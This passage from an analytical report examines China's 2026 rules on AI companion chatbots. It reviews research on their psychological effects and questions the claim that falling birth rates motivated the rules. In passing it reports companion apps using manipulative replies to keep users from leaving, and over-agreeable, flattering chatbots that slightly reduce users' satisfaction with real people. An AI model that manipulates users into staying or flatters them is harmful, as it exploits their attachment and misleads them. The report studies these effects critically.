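Ibrahim and colleagues studied those relationships directly. In their longest study, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations over three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people. The effect is small, even though the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do the most damage, such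 as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But a slight disappointment with one's friends could grow over two years, and nobody has yet run a trial long enough to find out whether it does.

The best evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from people who mostly weren't looking to them for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break. Neither mood nor broader wellbeing changed. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to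 give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably included few people deeply attached to a chatbot.

None of these trials can rule out rare and severe harm. If a companion pushed one user in 10,000 towards self-harm, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no such person. For suicide, regulators have to rely on individual cases like the American ones, where it is hard to say what would have happened without the chatbot.

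### Relief for lonely and bereaved people

The evidence of short-term benefit is about as good as the evidence of harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief. All three researchers who studied manipulative goodbyes also worked on this paper, and the findings are compatible because an app can comfort someone for a quarter of an hour and then make it hard to leave.

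Just Security cites research in which brief chatbot exchanges eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. This can be consistent with the Stanford finding that people with small social networks fare worst, because one kind of study measures how people feel after a chat, while the other compares people who have been chatting for months. Isolated people could feel better after every conversation and still be worse off than average because they were worse off to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to chatbots, reports that 90 percent of the users in one sample were lonely, well above the rate among comparable students.

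The review also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming. This counts against the assumption that companions are unusually addictive, though most of the participants who chatted with a companion had presumably not become romantically attached to it.

Long-term users of Replika describe both friendship and dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which summarises several studies of the app, describes a group of "satisfied dependents" who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similarly mixed result from another study. A regulator would need to consider both loneliness and dependence to see these mixed effects.

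There is much less evidence about how AI companions affect bereaved people. Some Chinese users had spent years training a persona to speak in a dead relative's voice, and they mourned it when the apps removed it. Their grief shows how attached they were, but not whether the persona had helped them live with the death or kept them from accepting it.

### What Chinese surveys can and cannot show

The trials and long-term studies recruited mainly in the United States and Britain. Chinese data come mostly from surveys. Officials and state media rely on one by the China Youth and Children Research Center, which surveyed more than 8,500 minors from June to August 2025. About 20 percent preferred chatting only with AI. Just Security reported that a similar share tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves. According to China Daily, over 35 percent chatted with AI or shared their feelings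 with it, and 71 percent used it for homework. Huanqiu reported that only a little over 30 percent of families had set rules for its use.

The breakdown of uses probably covers only AI users. It shows 71 percent using AI for homework, but Huanqiu put the share of minors who had ever used AI at between 60 and 70 percent. If so, the children who chatted or shared feelings with AI made up between a fifth and a quarter of everyone surveyed.

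Surveys of young adults have found similar results. Almost half of the respondents in Sixth Tone's *China’s Gen Z Embraces AI* had used AI to meet emotional needs. Xin cites a report from the research arm of Soul, a Chinese social app, in which nearly 40 percent of young people sought emotional company from AI every day. Soul has a commercial interest in making this look normal, so its figure deserves less weight.

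These figures measure how common a behaviour or preference is, but they cannot show whether it does harm. A girl who says she would rather talk to AI may have lost friends because of it, turned to it after they dropped her, or just quarrelled with her mother that morning. A single survey would record the same answer in each case. Telling these cases apart would require surveying the same children repeatedly and checking their answers against reports from teachers or parents.

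### Which duties the evidence supports

By April 2026, a regulator who wanted only to protect users had enough reason to act. Studies of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, heavy use and attachment were already public, as were the deaths in the United States. But the evidence supports some of the rules' duties better than others.

The rule that a service must stop when the user asks to leave has the strongest evidence, because researchers have tested almost exactly the conduct it forbids. The ban on excessive catering to users has partial support. Agreeable chatbots make people slightly less satisfied with other people, and competition is unlikely to solve the problem because users prefer agreeable chatbots. The ban on inducing dependence rests on good evidence that warmth increases attachment, but the evidence that attachment then does harm is weak. This ban will also be hard to apply,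 because the moderately warm chatbot in the British trial created the strongest attachment, so a company could not comply just by removing the most extreme behaviour.

Crisis intervention rests on individual tragedies rather than trials, which is reasonable for a danger so rare and so grave.

Other duties are precautionary. Participants in the trials knew that they were talking to a machine and became attached anyway, so reminding users of this is honest but may not weaken the attachment. No trial has tested the two-hour reminder, and even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT study averaged under 28 minutes a day. The ban on virtual partners for minors also goes beyond the research, because the trials enrolled adults and the Chinese survey did not single out romance. Few ethics boards would approve a trial that randomly assigned minors to use virtual partners, so a government might wait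 indefinitely for proof.

Of the rules, the one against aiming to replace social contact matches the research least closely. The strongest evidence of displacement, from Zhao and colleagues, concerns ordinary assistants, which the Measures mostly exempt. But that study came out in November 2026, and in April of that year it was natural to assume that a chatbot built for company would displace more human contact than one used for recipes and spreadsheets. The mismatch is therefore only weak evidence that officials cared about intimacy with machines for reasons beyond loneliness.

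None of this research supports taking companions away from all adults at a week or two's notice. In the British trial, distress at parting rose in the final week, as people faced losing daily access to a chatbot they had used for a month. Replika users reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended their relationships. The Measures did not require ByteDance or Alibaba to take companions away from adults. If the aim was to protect users' mental health, the closures probably worked against it for some of the most attached users.

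## Where the birth-rate explanation came from and who supports it

Distress over the closures made people look for another reason behind the rules, and the birth rate was an obvious candidate. Western newspapers had already published the idea in February 2026, while the Measures were still a draft. The explanation's best-known supporters are three researchers at British and American institutions and a young designer in Chengdu. They differ in how sure they are, and none speaks for the Chinese government.

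### Two newspaper articles in February 2026

An early version of the birth-rate explanation appears in *Is this the way the world ends?* (2026), a Financial Times column that The Irish Times ran on 12 February. The column is about the growing distance between young men and women in many countries. The columnist interviewed Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab who had written an article on why American companies make AI girlfriends while Chinese companies make AI boyfriends. Qian said the Chinese apps are aimed at educated urban women aged 25 to 35.

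After describing the draft rules, the columnist wrote that Qian "thinks the Chinese government has one nervous eye" on the falling birth rate. This is an analyst's inference, paraphrased by the columnist. The customers Qian described are women of the age at which officials would most like them to marry, which gave officials a reason to worry but doesn't show that they acted on it. Qian also said it was hard to tell how serious these relationships are, since some women may post about an AI boyfriend to gain followers and others may hide a deep attachment.

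The New York Times covered the subject two weeks later. Business Standard's shortened reprint, *Women are falling in love with AI chatbots* (2026), is dated 26 February. The article opens with Phoebe Zhang, a 21-year-old student who had never dated a person but had been on more than 200 dates with AI boyfriends. The newspaper then states in its own voice that the Communist Party wants young women to marry and have babies, and that AI romance "is complicating" the effort to raise births.

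That is a journalist's framing, and it concerns an effect on births rather than the purpose of the rules. The article attributed the draft's warning against "design goals to replace social interaction" to the "lightning-fast adoption" of AI. A reader could easily miss the difference because the two statements are next to each other.

The article came closest to stating a motive in a comment from Hong Shen, who studies Chinese and American AI users at Carnegie Mellon University. The newspaper paraphrased Shen as noting that the government's obsession with low birth rates "may also be fueling a broader AI rethinking". The comment appears in The Star's fuller reprint, *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing*.

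Shen didn't make it entirely clear whose rethinking she meant. Her comment follows a passage about two companion apps, Xingye and Maoxiang, whose monthly downloads had fallen by about 95 percent from their peak. She thought some of the drop might be due to people switching to general-purpose chatbots, and then made her remark about birth rates. She next said regulating AI would treat only a symptom of women's loneliness in big cities, so she probably meant regulators. Even so, her claim was cautious, and her expertise is in users rather than government policy. The shortened reprint left the claim out.

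By June, at least one publication had stated the birth-rate motive without the earlier caution. *My AI Boyfriend*, an essay in The Yale Review about writing and AI, mentioned in passing that the Chinese government, "now, in a twist, worried about declining birth rates", had banned companies from aiming to replace social interaction. The essay presented the motive as common knowledge.

### What Matt Sheehan told the Wall Street Journal

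The explanation spread widely in the week the Measures took effect, after the Wall Street Journal interviewed Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Compton summarised the interview for Fox Business. Sheehan said Chinese officials dislike the idea of many people having deep emotional relationships with chatbots "that could take them out of the marriage market".

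The quotation stops there in the Fox Business version. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quoted the rest of the sentence, in which Sheehan also mentioned "negative psychological impacts", addiction, dependency and "a whole bunch of other social ills". Compton reported the fear of addiction in a separate paraphrase. The full sentence lists marriage first among several worries, and the government has openly stated most of the others.

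Sheehan also asked whether one could imagine 15 million women in China, a few years from now, calling a chatbot their partner and having no children for that reason. The number was hypothetical, not an estimate of how many women have AI partners now or a forecast of how many will.

Sheehan's remarks are also an analyst's inference, though he sounded more certain than Qian or Shen. He may have good grounds, since his colleague Scott Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. If someone close to the regulator had told Sheehan about a worry over marriage, his comment would be valuable second-hand testimony. But he mentions no such conversation or document in the quoted remarks.

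Sheehan's claim was also narrower than what people took from it. He described an outcome that officials would dislike, but they could dislike it and still have written the rule for other reasons.

The Economist published an article on China and AI romance on 16 July. According to Harrison Dupré, both the magazine and the Journal reported that worries about the birth rate were one of Beijing's "core motivations". She attributes this to the two publications and not to any official, so it counts here as journalists' framing. It is still a stronger claim than Sheehan's, because he didn't rank the worries or call any of them central.

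### Whether Sheehan contradicted his earlier paper

In February, on the day the New York Times article came out, Singer and Sheehan published the paper on the draft rules cited in earlier sections. Its section on why China was concerned discusses the country's history of anti-addiction rules and the American suicide cases. The paper never mentions marriage or births, but when Sheehan explained the rules in July, he put the marriage market first.

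The two accounts are compatible. The paper traced the origins of particular requirements, such as crisis intervention and break reminders, and the American cases explain those well. The interview was about what officials would like or dislike more generally. A reporter writing about birth rates would also probably ask about them and quote the part of the answer that fitted the story. Sheehan did not withdraw anything he had written, since he still named addiction and psychological harm.

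Still, the omission in February suggests that the two specialists lacked good evidence of a birth-rate motive. They had set out to explain why China was worried about AI companions and had time to check their sources, so their paper was the natural place to mention one. Sheehan may have learned something new between February and July. Or he may have always assumed that births were in the background but thought this too speculative for a policy paper, or not considered the question until a journalist raised it.

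The July interview would be strong evidence only if the first possibility were true, and nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that it is. The paper seems the better guide to what shaped the draft, and the interview seems best treated as an informed guess about what else officials had in mind.

### How a suspected factor became the cause

Harrison Dupré's article makes the claim at different strengths. The headline is "China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions Because Not Enough Babies Are Being Born". Harrison Dupré writes in the opening line that China is "willing to kill off" AI companions to get more children, but two paragraphs later calls the birth rate "one of" the core motivations. Further down, Harrison Dupré acknowledges that a country might have several reasons to curb emotional dependence on AI.

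The full article gives a reasonable idea of the evidence, but the headline alone suggests that births were the whole explanation. The word "because" in the headline also implies that China would have left AI companions alone if its birth rate had been higher, which nobody quoted in the article claimed.

Futurism repeated a simplification that had probably begun at the Journal, the newspaper that interviewed Sheehan. The Journal's link contains the words "china wants more babies so its cracking down on chatbot love affairs", where "so" has the same causal meaning as "because". Headline writers often work separately from reporters, and a headline saying that one analyst considers birth rates part of the motive would attract fewer readers.

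Other outlets changed the claim in different ways:

- The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026) only set the two subjects side by side. Its first sentence gave the aim of the rules as protecting people from the harms of virtual romance.
- ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026) told Indian readers that Beijing wants people "to stop dating machines and start having babies". It credited the Journal's reporting, but where Sheehan had said "they", it wrote "regulators".
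- Ajel News' *AI relationships spark marriage concerns in China as new laws emerge* (2026), from Saudi Arabia, turned the inference into a warning by "Chinese officials", whom its summary does not name.
- Notebookcheck, a technology site, wrote that China had acted "citing" concerns that included the falling birth rate. Neither the statement of purpose in the Measures nor the CAC official's reported remarks cite any such thing.
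- Sanz (2026), in *En China se han puesto de moda las novias IA*, went furthest. The Spanish article's summary states as fact that AI girlfriends are already lowering the birth rate. It also has the sexes the wrong way round for a market that, by Qian's account, mostly sells boyfriends to women.

The versions from Ajel News and Notebookcheck are the most misleading because they present the birth rate as a motive disclosed by an official, when an American analyst had only suggested it. Someone who searched for official confirmation in late July could have found both articles and reasonably concluded that officials had confirmed the motive.

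The volume of coverage also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fox Business, Futurism and ThePrint all relied on the same interview with Sheehan, so with Qian and Shen there are only three sources. All three study Chinese AI, and the fact that each thought of births is some evidence for the explanation. But they seem to have started from the same two premises, that the government wants more babies and that a chatbot can take the place of a boyfriend. Anyone who accepts both will suspect a birth-rate motive, whether or not any official considered it.

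### Suspicion among Chinese users

Chinese users also offered a version of the birth-rate explanation. In the Associated Press story that Fortune published on 10 August, Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, said that any app that makes women "too engaged to give birth in real life" gets banned. She added that she had no need or desire to have children. The reporter wrote that she was echoing "suspicions among many Chinese" but gave no number, so it is unclear how common the view is.

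Not everyone upset by the rules shared the birth-rate explanation. Li Linlin, who lost an AI boyfriend of two years, said it was as if their parents had forced them to separate. That complaint is about being treated like a child, and is consistent with any of the proposed motives.

Unlike the analysts' more careful remarks, Song's can be tested. If the government banned every virtual product that kept women from having children, it would almost certainly have banned otome games, in which handsome fictional men court a female player. At least several million young Chinese have had a romance of this kind since 2017, according to China Youth Daily's *在另个次元说爱你* (2026). 彭 (2026), in *4个虚拟伴侣，让这位社会学家重新思考亲密关系*, reports that one such game, Love and Deepspace, quickly passed 50 million players worldwide.

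Both articles came out after the Measures took effect and describe the games as a current pastime. The article in China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the party's Communist Youth League, is sympathetic. One player, a social worker, says she left a boyfriend who belittled her job and now devotes herself to a fictional pop idol.

So Song's rule is too broad. A narrower version might still hold, because a chatbot that responds to whatever a woman tells it may seem a more serious rival to a husband than a character with scripted lines. Officials might also think that games are another department's responsibility. But if fear of childlessness were strong enough to drive new rules in 2026, one might expect to see signs of it in how party newspapers write about women who prefer fictional men.

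### What Chinese newspapers and scholars have said

The closest thing to an official Chinese statement of the birth-rate explanation is a line about AI upending views on "employment, childbirth, and education" in the 2025 safety framework from the CAC's standards committee. That line is about AI in general, not companions.

A closer match is *AI时代我们还需要恋爱婚育吗？* ("Do we still need love, marriage and childbirth in the age of AI?"), a panel discussion in China Women's News, the newspaper of the party-led All-China Women's Federation. The web portal Sina carried a copy on 4 July 2026, the day Alibaba told Qwen users that their companions would be removed. The discussion is probably older, since one speaker says "nearly 70 years" have passed since 1956. If so, it took place before the draft was published or at about the same time.

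Two of the three guests have links to the state. Ye Wenzhen is a vice-president of the Chinese Women's Research Society, and Li Jin is deputy head of the sociology institute at a provincial academy of social sciences. The third, Liu Yonghe, is a child psychologist and author.

Liu saw "huge risks" in using AI lovers to replace human ones. Liu warned that people might lose a realistic sense of themselves, withdraw from others and become socially anxious, develop serious psychological problems, or neglect their work and studies. These concerns are very close to the protective explanation. Liu did not mention having fewer children as a risk, even though the discussion was about childbirth as well as love.

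Elsewhere, Li argued that births supply workers and consumers, pass on culture and support the pension system. The moderator asked how AI could help revive people's enthusiasm for having children. Ye treated AI as a tool for raising the birth rate rather than a threat to it, and suggested using it to make patriotic short videos about childbirth, explain government support to young couples, improve fertility medicine and keep records of children's development.

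In one passage, Ye came near the birth-rate explanation, saying that AI needs ethical limits and should serve people in emotional life, marriage and childbearing without replacing them. Someone who believed this would probably welcome the clause in the Measures against aiming to replace social contact. The panel shows that people in state-linked institutions were already thinking about AI lovers and births together, but not that they blamed AI lovers for low birth rates. The Women's Federation was also not among the five agencies that issued the Measures.

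Ding Yu, a sociologist at Sun Yat-sen University, has long studied women's lives in marriage, childbearing and work, and spent more than four years researching virtual lovers. Her team collected 21,749 questionnaires on love, marriage and having children from unmarried people born between 1990 and 2005. Beijing Youth Daily's *虚拟恋人是慰藉还是陷阱* (2026) reported in October that 46.36 percent of respondents were relaxed about whether they married.

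That article discussed virtual lovers alongside indifference to marriage, which is further than most state-run outlets have gone. But Ding herself did not sound alarmed. She told China Youth Daily that people often choose a virtual lover for simple reasons, such as a handsome face or a pleasant voice, and that quite a few already have a partner. When Peng discussed the Measures in an article about her work, the aims mentioned were the familiar ones of preventing dependence and protecting users' real relationships.

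State media aimed at foreigners kept to the same subject after the July headlines. *Beijing Review*, a state magazine, published *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) on 27 July, after the birth-rate explanation had spread around the world. The article opens with a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who thanks her smart speaker, rather than with a young woman and her AI boyfriend, and it does not respond to the foreign press.

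### What official silence can prove

Officials' failure to mention births makes the motive less likely, but how much less depends on how likely they would have been to mention it if they had it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials with the motive would have revealed it publicly half the time, and that officials without it would never have mentioned it. Silence would then halve the odds that the motive existed. If officials with the motive would have revealed it only one time in ten, silence would reduce the odds by a tenth.

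The lower figure may be closer to the truth if officials expected ridicule, and Song's reaction suggests they would have faced it. They could also have considered "real-world relationships" a polite phrase that included marriage, and so felt no need to say more.

However, the women's newspaper printed Ye's proposal for patriotic videos about childbirth, and a warning that AI lovers were bad for families would have looked ordinary beside it. The official account of the Measures contains no such warning, which is therefore mild evidence against births as a leading motive but hardly any evidence against births as a minor one.

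The official account does not mention the birth rate, but a great deal of other Chinese political speech remains unexamined. Deputies to the national legislature submit thousands of suggestions every year, and one of these may well have linked AI romance to the birth rate. That alone would be one deputy's opinion. But government departments must answer these suggestions in writing, and a reply in which the CAC accepted the link would be far better evidence than any remark by a foreign analyst.

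## Whether AI romance could reduce marriages and births

The birth-rate explanation is right only if officials believed that AI romance could reduce births in China. They may have been mistaken, but people are more likely to worry about a plausible danger than an implausible one. The explanation's plausibility therefore depends partly on whether AI romance could have this effect and how large it might be.

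### Births and marriages

China's population fell by 3.39 million in 2025, to about 1.405 billion, according to official figures in Caixin's *China’s Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026). Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) put the birth rate at 5.6 per 1,000 people. CommBank's *China's population falls for fourth straight year* (2026) reports that ageing and a shrinking workforce are straining pension budgets, which gives the government practical reasons to care about the decline.

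Births in China fell every year from 2022 to 2025 except 2024, a Year of the Dragon, which many parents consider lucky. Tencent News' *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026) gives the National Health Commission's figures: 10.62 million births in 2021, 9.56 million in 2022, 9.02 million in 2023, 9.54 million in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025.

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if birth rates at each age stayed at current levels. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The United Nations estimated China's rate at 1.01 for 2024, according to *Weekly Review 8/2025* (2025) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. Births fell by 17 percent the following year, so the rate for 2025 was probably below one. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025*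 (2026) gives no total fertility rate, so the available figures are estimates.

Marriage rates affect births because most Chinese children have married parents, as BOFIT points out. Births tend to fall soon after a year with few marriages. In 2025, 6.765 million couples registered a marriage, 10.8 percent more than in 2024, according to a Ministry of Civil Affairs bulletin reported by Global Times (2026). That implies only about 6.1 million in 2024, the year before births dropped sharply.

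The recovery didn't last. Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026) reports 4.65 million marriages from January to September 2026. Registrations fell 6 percent year on year in the first quarter, 9 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third.

The steepest fall in marriages came in the quarter when the Measures took effect and adults lost their AI partners. This barely tests whether the closures encouraged marriage, because few couples meet and marry within eleven weeks. The fall is also measured against an unusually good quarter, soon after a May 2025 reform let couples register anywhere in the country.

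### What the government does to raise births

Government measures to raise the number of births are the strongest circumstantial support for the birth-rate explanation. These measures could cost about 180 billion yuan ($25.8 billion) in 2026, according to a Reuters estimate in UNN's *China's population shrinks for the fourth consecutive year*. Parents receive a childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. By July, the 2026 subsidy had reached 25.16 million people.

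The government also aimed to make childbirth and prenatal checks free to patients in 2026. DW's *中国拟于2026年起实现生娃“零自付”* (2025) reported that the plan excludes drugs that the insurance scheme doesn't list and women who choose a more expensive standard of hospital care. The number of nursery places grew by 16 percent in 2025, to 6.66 million.

Some of the measures are meant to encourage marriage itself, such as the tax breaks for matchmaking services that DW mentions. Lin (2026), in *前三季度全国结婚登记464.8万对*, describes local schemes such as a 40,000-yuan housing subsidy in the city of Huangshi for couples within a year of their first marriage. One village in Dongguan gave newlyweds 3,888 yuan each, vouchers for wedding pastries and, if they had met at the village's matchmaking festival, money for a trip.

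A government that rewards people for meeting at a matchmaking festival could easily dislike a product that keeps them at home with a chatbot. The National Development and Reform Commission, one of the five agencies behind the Measures, also has a professional interest in population trends. In February 2025, it published an article forecasting that the population would fall to 1.212 billion by 2050. But the five agencies did not include the health commission, which handles much of the policy on births, or the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers marriages.

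Nearly all of these measures make marriage and children cheaper. The closest thing to a penalty is a 13 percent tax on condoms and other contraceptives. Lei Haichao, who heads the health commission, recently wrote that China should try to stabilise the number of births. He proposed subsidies, maternity insurance, nurseries and better healthcare for women and children. His list, as reported by Tencent News, included nothing about AI or how people spend their free time.

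### How many people have an AI partner

The proposed effect is that a person takes an AI partner and, as a result, dates less, doesn't marry, and has fewer children than they would have had. Not everyone who reaches one step goes on to the next, so the number of people who have fewer children because of AI romance must be smaller than the number who take AI partners.

Nobody has a good count of AI romances in China. *Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026) describes millions of users, mainly young women, forming romantic connections with a single AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, but the figures it gives don't directly count those relationships. Soul had 29.4 million monthly users in 2022, and more than 3.59 million took part in discussions about romance by 2024. According to The Star, MiniMax, which runs Xingye in China and Talkie abroad, reported over 147 million users for the two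 apps together. That total includes users outside China and people who wanted only a friend or a game.

Surveys don't settle the matter either, because people can confide in a chatbot without considering it a romantic partner. The Tencent Research Institute surveyed Chinese people aged 18 to 40 in April 2026, and the University of Technology Sydney reported the results (UTS, 2026). Over 70 percent of users had an emotional connection with an AI companion. When something was difficult to talk about, 56 percent turned to AI and 14.4 percent to a person.

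Estimates of how many Americans have had romantic relationships with AI vary widely with the question and the sample. UTS cites a survey by a counselling practice in which 28 percent of Americans had an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. In the year-long Stanford study of Character.AI users, the figure was 3.6 percent among those still using chatbots.

According to the market data firm Sensor Tower, downloads of Xingye and Maoxiang fell 95 percent, which suggests that dedicated companion apps may be past their peak popularity. That could have given some comfort to an official who feared a growing threat to marriage. But downloads count only new installations, so the apps may have kept many of their existing users.

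### Whether AI partners replace human ones

Interviews provide the best evidence that AI romance can put people off dating. Lai and Cheon interviewed 16 Chinese users of Soul's AI boyfriend, mostly women, and found that some had raised their standards for men. One said that if she couldn't find someone like the AI boyfriend, "maybe I'd rather not date at all".

The same woman had from the start disliked the AI calling her "baby", and was shocked when it once called her by a stranger's name. Others complained that it was bossy, forgot what they had told it, and tried to sell them virtual gifts. When one user told the AI about something painful, it suggested that she buy a virtual "teddy bear ice cream". The AI partners these women were comparing with men had clear faults of their own.

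For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) also spoke to 16 people aged 18 to 26 with a current or former AI partner. A 23-year-old woman said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, but didn't think it was a big problem. Others thought they had become better at relationships. One described her AI girlfriend as a "trial run" that gave her the confidence to make friends at college, and a man said his had made him a better boyfriend.

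A 20-year-old user of the Chinese app Maoxiang gave the answer that least fits the birth-rate explanation. Her AI boyfriend was close to her ideal, and she doubted that any man in her life could match him, so she felt she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, even without love, as long as it didn't harm her. Her AI romance had made her less interested in finding love but, if anything, more willing to marry.

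Each study had 16 participants, so the interviews can show that an effect is possible but not how common it is. Chen and Hiniker, who recruited people willing to discuss their AI partners, warn against treating participants' accounts as proof of cause and effect.

Larger studies suggest that many people have both a human partner and an AI one. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, about 15 percent regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Only 1.1 percent of the posts explicitly described replacing human relationships, and 4.1 percent came from people whose human partners knew about the AI.

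People often cite the Reddit study for its finding that 72.1 percent of posts came from users who were "single or made no mention" of a human partner. That figure includes users who may have had partners but didn't mention them, so it doesn't show how many were single. The posts also came from an English-speaking forum, where few people face the same pressure to marry as Chinese women in their late twenties.

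Chinese evidence comes from small samples. *The Real Her?* (2025) interviewed 14 women in China who considered themselves in romantic or intimate relationships with AI. They gave their companions roles ranging from friend and mentor to lover, worried about relying on them too much, and saw a need for balance. Ding Yu, the sociologist who studied virtual lovers, found that quite a few people who had one already had a human partner.

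### Whether fewer dates would mean fewer children

No study seems to have followed people with AI partners for long enough to see whether they marry, because the apps are too new. People in China marry most often between 25 and 29, and by one industry estimate most companion users are 18 to 24. So if AI boyfriends are keeping women from marrying, much of the effect would not yet be visible in the official figures.

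Someone who dates less at 21 may marry at 29 instead of 27. A delay would reduce births at first and could reduce the total, since older couples have less time for a second child, but most of the births might still take place. A survey about interest in dating would not show whether people were delaying marriage or had decided to stay single.

The link between marriage and births is much firmer than the link between AI romance and marriage, because so few Chinese children have unmarried parents. A woman who never marries will probably have no children. But AI has prevented a birth only if she would otherwise have married and had a child, which isn't true of many users.

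### People who were already avoiding marriage

People may take AI partners because they are not dating, rather than the other way round. Phoebe Zhang, the student with two AI boyfriends in the New York Times article, had never dated anyone and thought dating was too much trouble. Mercury Lu, a 24-year-old in Shanghai in the same article, said she had no time or energy for dating. Either woman might well have been single even without a chatbot.

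Research describes similar people. At least four of the interviewees in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), including two young women who used Xingye, had never had a human partner. *Factors influencing single young adults’ intentions to accept AI virtual companion apps* treats loneliness as something single people feel before they use the apps, and AI companions as a possible supplement to other emotional support.

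In the Reddit study, however, 93.5 percent had formed their bond with an AI partner by accident, often while using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, ThePrint reported. Some of them may have had no objection to dating before. Dislike of dating and use of AI partners could also reinforce each other. For example, a woman who finds dating tiresome might try an AI boyfriend and then find real men even more tiresome.

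The usual surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had recently used apps such as Xingye and Maoxiang. It relied on users' judgment of whether AI had displaced their offline social life. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and the survey had no comparison group of non-users.

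A better study would start with people who have no AI partner and check whether those who later get one go on fewer dates than similar people who don't. Researchers could also use the closures of July 2026 to compare people who lost an AI partner on Doubao with people whose app stayed open, although many in the first group have probably found a replacement.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much the size of the effect depends on guesses:

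B = N × d × f / T

B is the number of births lost per year. The other four quantities are assumptions:

- **N**, the number of women with AI partners, is 15 million. This is Matt Sheehan's hypothetical number, equal to about one in twelve of the women aged 20 to 39 that China had in 2024.
- **f**, the number of children each woman would otherwise have had, is 1. That is close to the national total fertility rate, but women who like AI partners might have had fewer.
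- **T**, the number of years over which those births would have fallen, is 15, roughly from age 25 to 40.
- **d**, the share of the women who forgo children because of the AI, is unknown. The table tries two values.

| Assumed d | Births lost per year | Compared with 7.92 million births in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all of the women) | 1,000,000 | 12.6 percent |
| 0.05 (one in 20) | 50,000 | 0.6 percent |

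If AI romance reduced China's births by a million a year, the loss would be a national emergency, but a reduction of 50,000 would be hard to notice when annual births fell by 1.62 million between 2024 and 2025.

In Sheehan's scenario, as The News International quotes it, the women have chatbot partners "and therefore they're not having kids". The "therefore" holds only if every one of them would have had children without the AI (d = 1), which is the part of the argument that needs evidence.

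The real value of d is almost certainly far below 1, since some of these women would have stayed childless anyway and others will have both an AI boyfriend and a baby. For China's births to fall by even 1 percent, about 8 percent of the 15 million would have to forgo a child because of the AI. That is possible, but the interviews and surveys contain no evidence that it is happening.

The formula also ignores men. It follows one fixed group of women, so the losses would continue after 15 years if younger women kept taking up AI partners. It counts only births lost. If an AI partner gives some shy people the confidence to date, as it apparently did for a few of Chen and Hiniker's participants, the births that follow would offset part of the loss.

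### Work, housing and unequal marriages

Many critics of the birth-rate explanation think AI boyfriends are a result of the problem, not its cause. Births in China fell from 14.7 million in 2019 (BOFIT, *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year*, 2026) to 9.02 million in 2023. That was more than four-fifths of the fall between 2019 and 2025. Soul launched its AI companion feature only in September 2024.

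Part of the decline would have happened whatever young people wanted, because the number of women aged 20 to 39 in China fell from 224 million in 2002 to 183 million in 2024. *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (Yi, 2026) compares fertility after decades of the one-child policy to a boulder rolling down a hill. When that policy ended in 2016, a projection put births in 2025 at 14.33 million, almost twice the actual number.

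The other common explanations are also older than AI romance. DW lists the cost of raising and educating children, uncertain employment and slower economic growth. Caixin's *推行全国通办，发放结婚奖励，结婚登记量为何仍下降？* (2026) links the long decline in marriages to fewer people of marrying age, later first marriages, and young people's working and living conditions. Jiang Quanbao, a professor of labour economics in Beijing, thinks giving young people somewhere to live would encourage them to marry and have children.

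The demands of marriage may also lead some women to stay single. A commentary on ChinaTechNews cites housework, emotional labour, the expectations placed on mothers and patriarchal pressure among the reasons AI partners appeal to women in particular. Rose Luqiu, who teaches journalism at Hong Kong Baptist University, told the New York Times that the apps offer emotional support that many women find hard to get from men. Alibaba's removal of a feature from Qwen will not change the minds of women who stay single for these reasons.

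Hong Shen likewise said that regulating AI would treat only a symptom, and she counted gender norms among the causes. *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar argument from experience. Zhang, a South China Morning Post reporter and not the student of the same name, had tried AI lovers and found them better than "90 per cent of real men". She wants policymakers to support people looking for comfort instead of dealing only with the surface of the problem.

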